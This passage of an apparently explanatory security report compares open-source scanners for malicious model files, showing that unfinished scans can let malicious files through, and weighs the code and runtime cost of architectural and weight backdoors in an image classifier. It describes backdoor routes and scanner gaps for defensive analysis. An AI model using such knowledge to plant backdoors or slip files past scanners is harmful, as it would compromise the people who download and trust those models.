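Users have to rely more on a model's source to guard against weight backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 200* recommends using only models from trusted sources and checking their digital signatures, though a valid signature can't rule out a backdoor that the publisher planted.

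### Unsupported formats and unfinished scans

A scanner can also miss a malicious file because it never reaches a verdict. In August 2026, Lan and colleagues recorded how often each of three open-source scanners produced a clear security verdict on the 135 labelled groups in their benchmark of pickle and PyTorch files. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 70 malicious groups each scanner missed, depending on whether the calculation includes groups without a verdict.

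| Scanner | Groups with a clear verdict | Malicious groups detected | Missed, counting only clear verdicts | Missed, counting all malicious groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 (100%) | 70 | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | 110 (81.5%) | 60 | 0% | 14% |
| ModelScan | 67 (49.6%) | 22 | 0% | 69% |

ModelScan missed no malicious groups in the scans it finished, but it didn't finish scanning most of the malicious groups. Anyone who treated an unfinished scan as a pass would have let those groups through. ModelAudit and Fickling each detected every malicious group that ModelScan didn't finish, so a second scanner can help, though it also adds false alarms.

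The benchmark didn't include Guardian or JFrog's scanner, and it can't show how often scans of ONNX or SavedModel files go unfinished. The closest figure for ONNX comes from Küchler and colleagues, whose checker for leaks between users reached no result on most of the files they tried. A simple structural rule should be able to process more files because it doesn't have to prove anything about the data.

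When a scan ends without a verdict, a company can block the file until someone has checked it. The Hub, however, can label a file "Safe" even if no scanner supports it, as it did in the two Skops attacks, so the user has no reason to look further.

### The cost to attackers

Supporters of structural signatures can reply that a rule is useful even if it misses some backdoors, because catching the simplest ones makes attackers put in more work. Langford and colleagues provide some evidence on how much more. They built 12 kinds of backdoor in a small image classifier, and all of them worked on every triggered image without reducing accuracy on clean ones. The table shows how much code a minimal version of each kind required, and how much longer the researchers' own versions took to run.

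| Route of the signal | Extra lines of code, untargeted attack | Extra lines of code, targeted attack | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6 to 9 | 7 or 8 | 4.3% to 6.0% |
| Interleaved | 15 to 22 | 16 to 20 | 6.2% to 8.0% |
| Shared | 6 to 8 | More than 100 | 3.5% to 4.5%, but 11,380% for one targeted design |

An attacker who wants to choose the model's answer needs at least twice as much code for a shared path as for a separate one. One shared-path design also makes the model about 115 times slower, which a user would almost certainly notice. But if the attacker only wants to ruin the answer, a shared path takes no more code.

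Even 100 lines of code isn't much for a skilled programmer, and language models can now write much of it. The first attacker also does most of the work, because others can copy a design once it is public. A line count doesn't include the work of inventing the design and making it reliable, so it may understate the effort for someone starting from scratch.

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the model's weights instead of its architecture. BadNets, a weight backdoor, works about as well as an architectural one when the victim uses the model unchanged, so even a rule that blocked every architectural backdoor would give such users limited protection. The rule would be more useful to people who retrain models from scratch.

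Whether a rule deters an attacker depends on what the attacker expects to gain. If a simple backdoor costs $1,000 to make and one that the rule misses costs $5,000, the rule would stop an attacker who expects to gain $3,000 but not one who expects $1 million. It could therefore do more for a hobbyist, whose model is hardly worth attacking, than for a bank that uses a downloaded model to read cheques.
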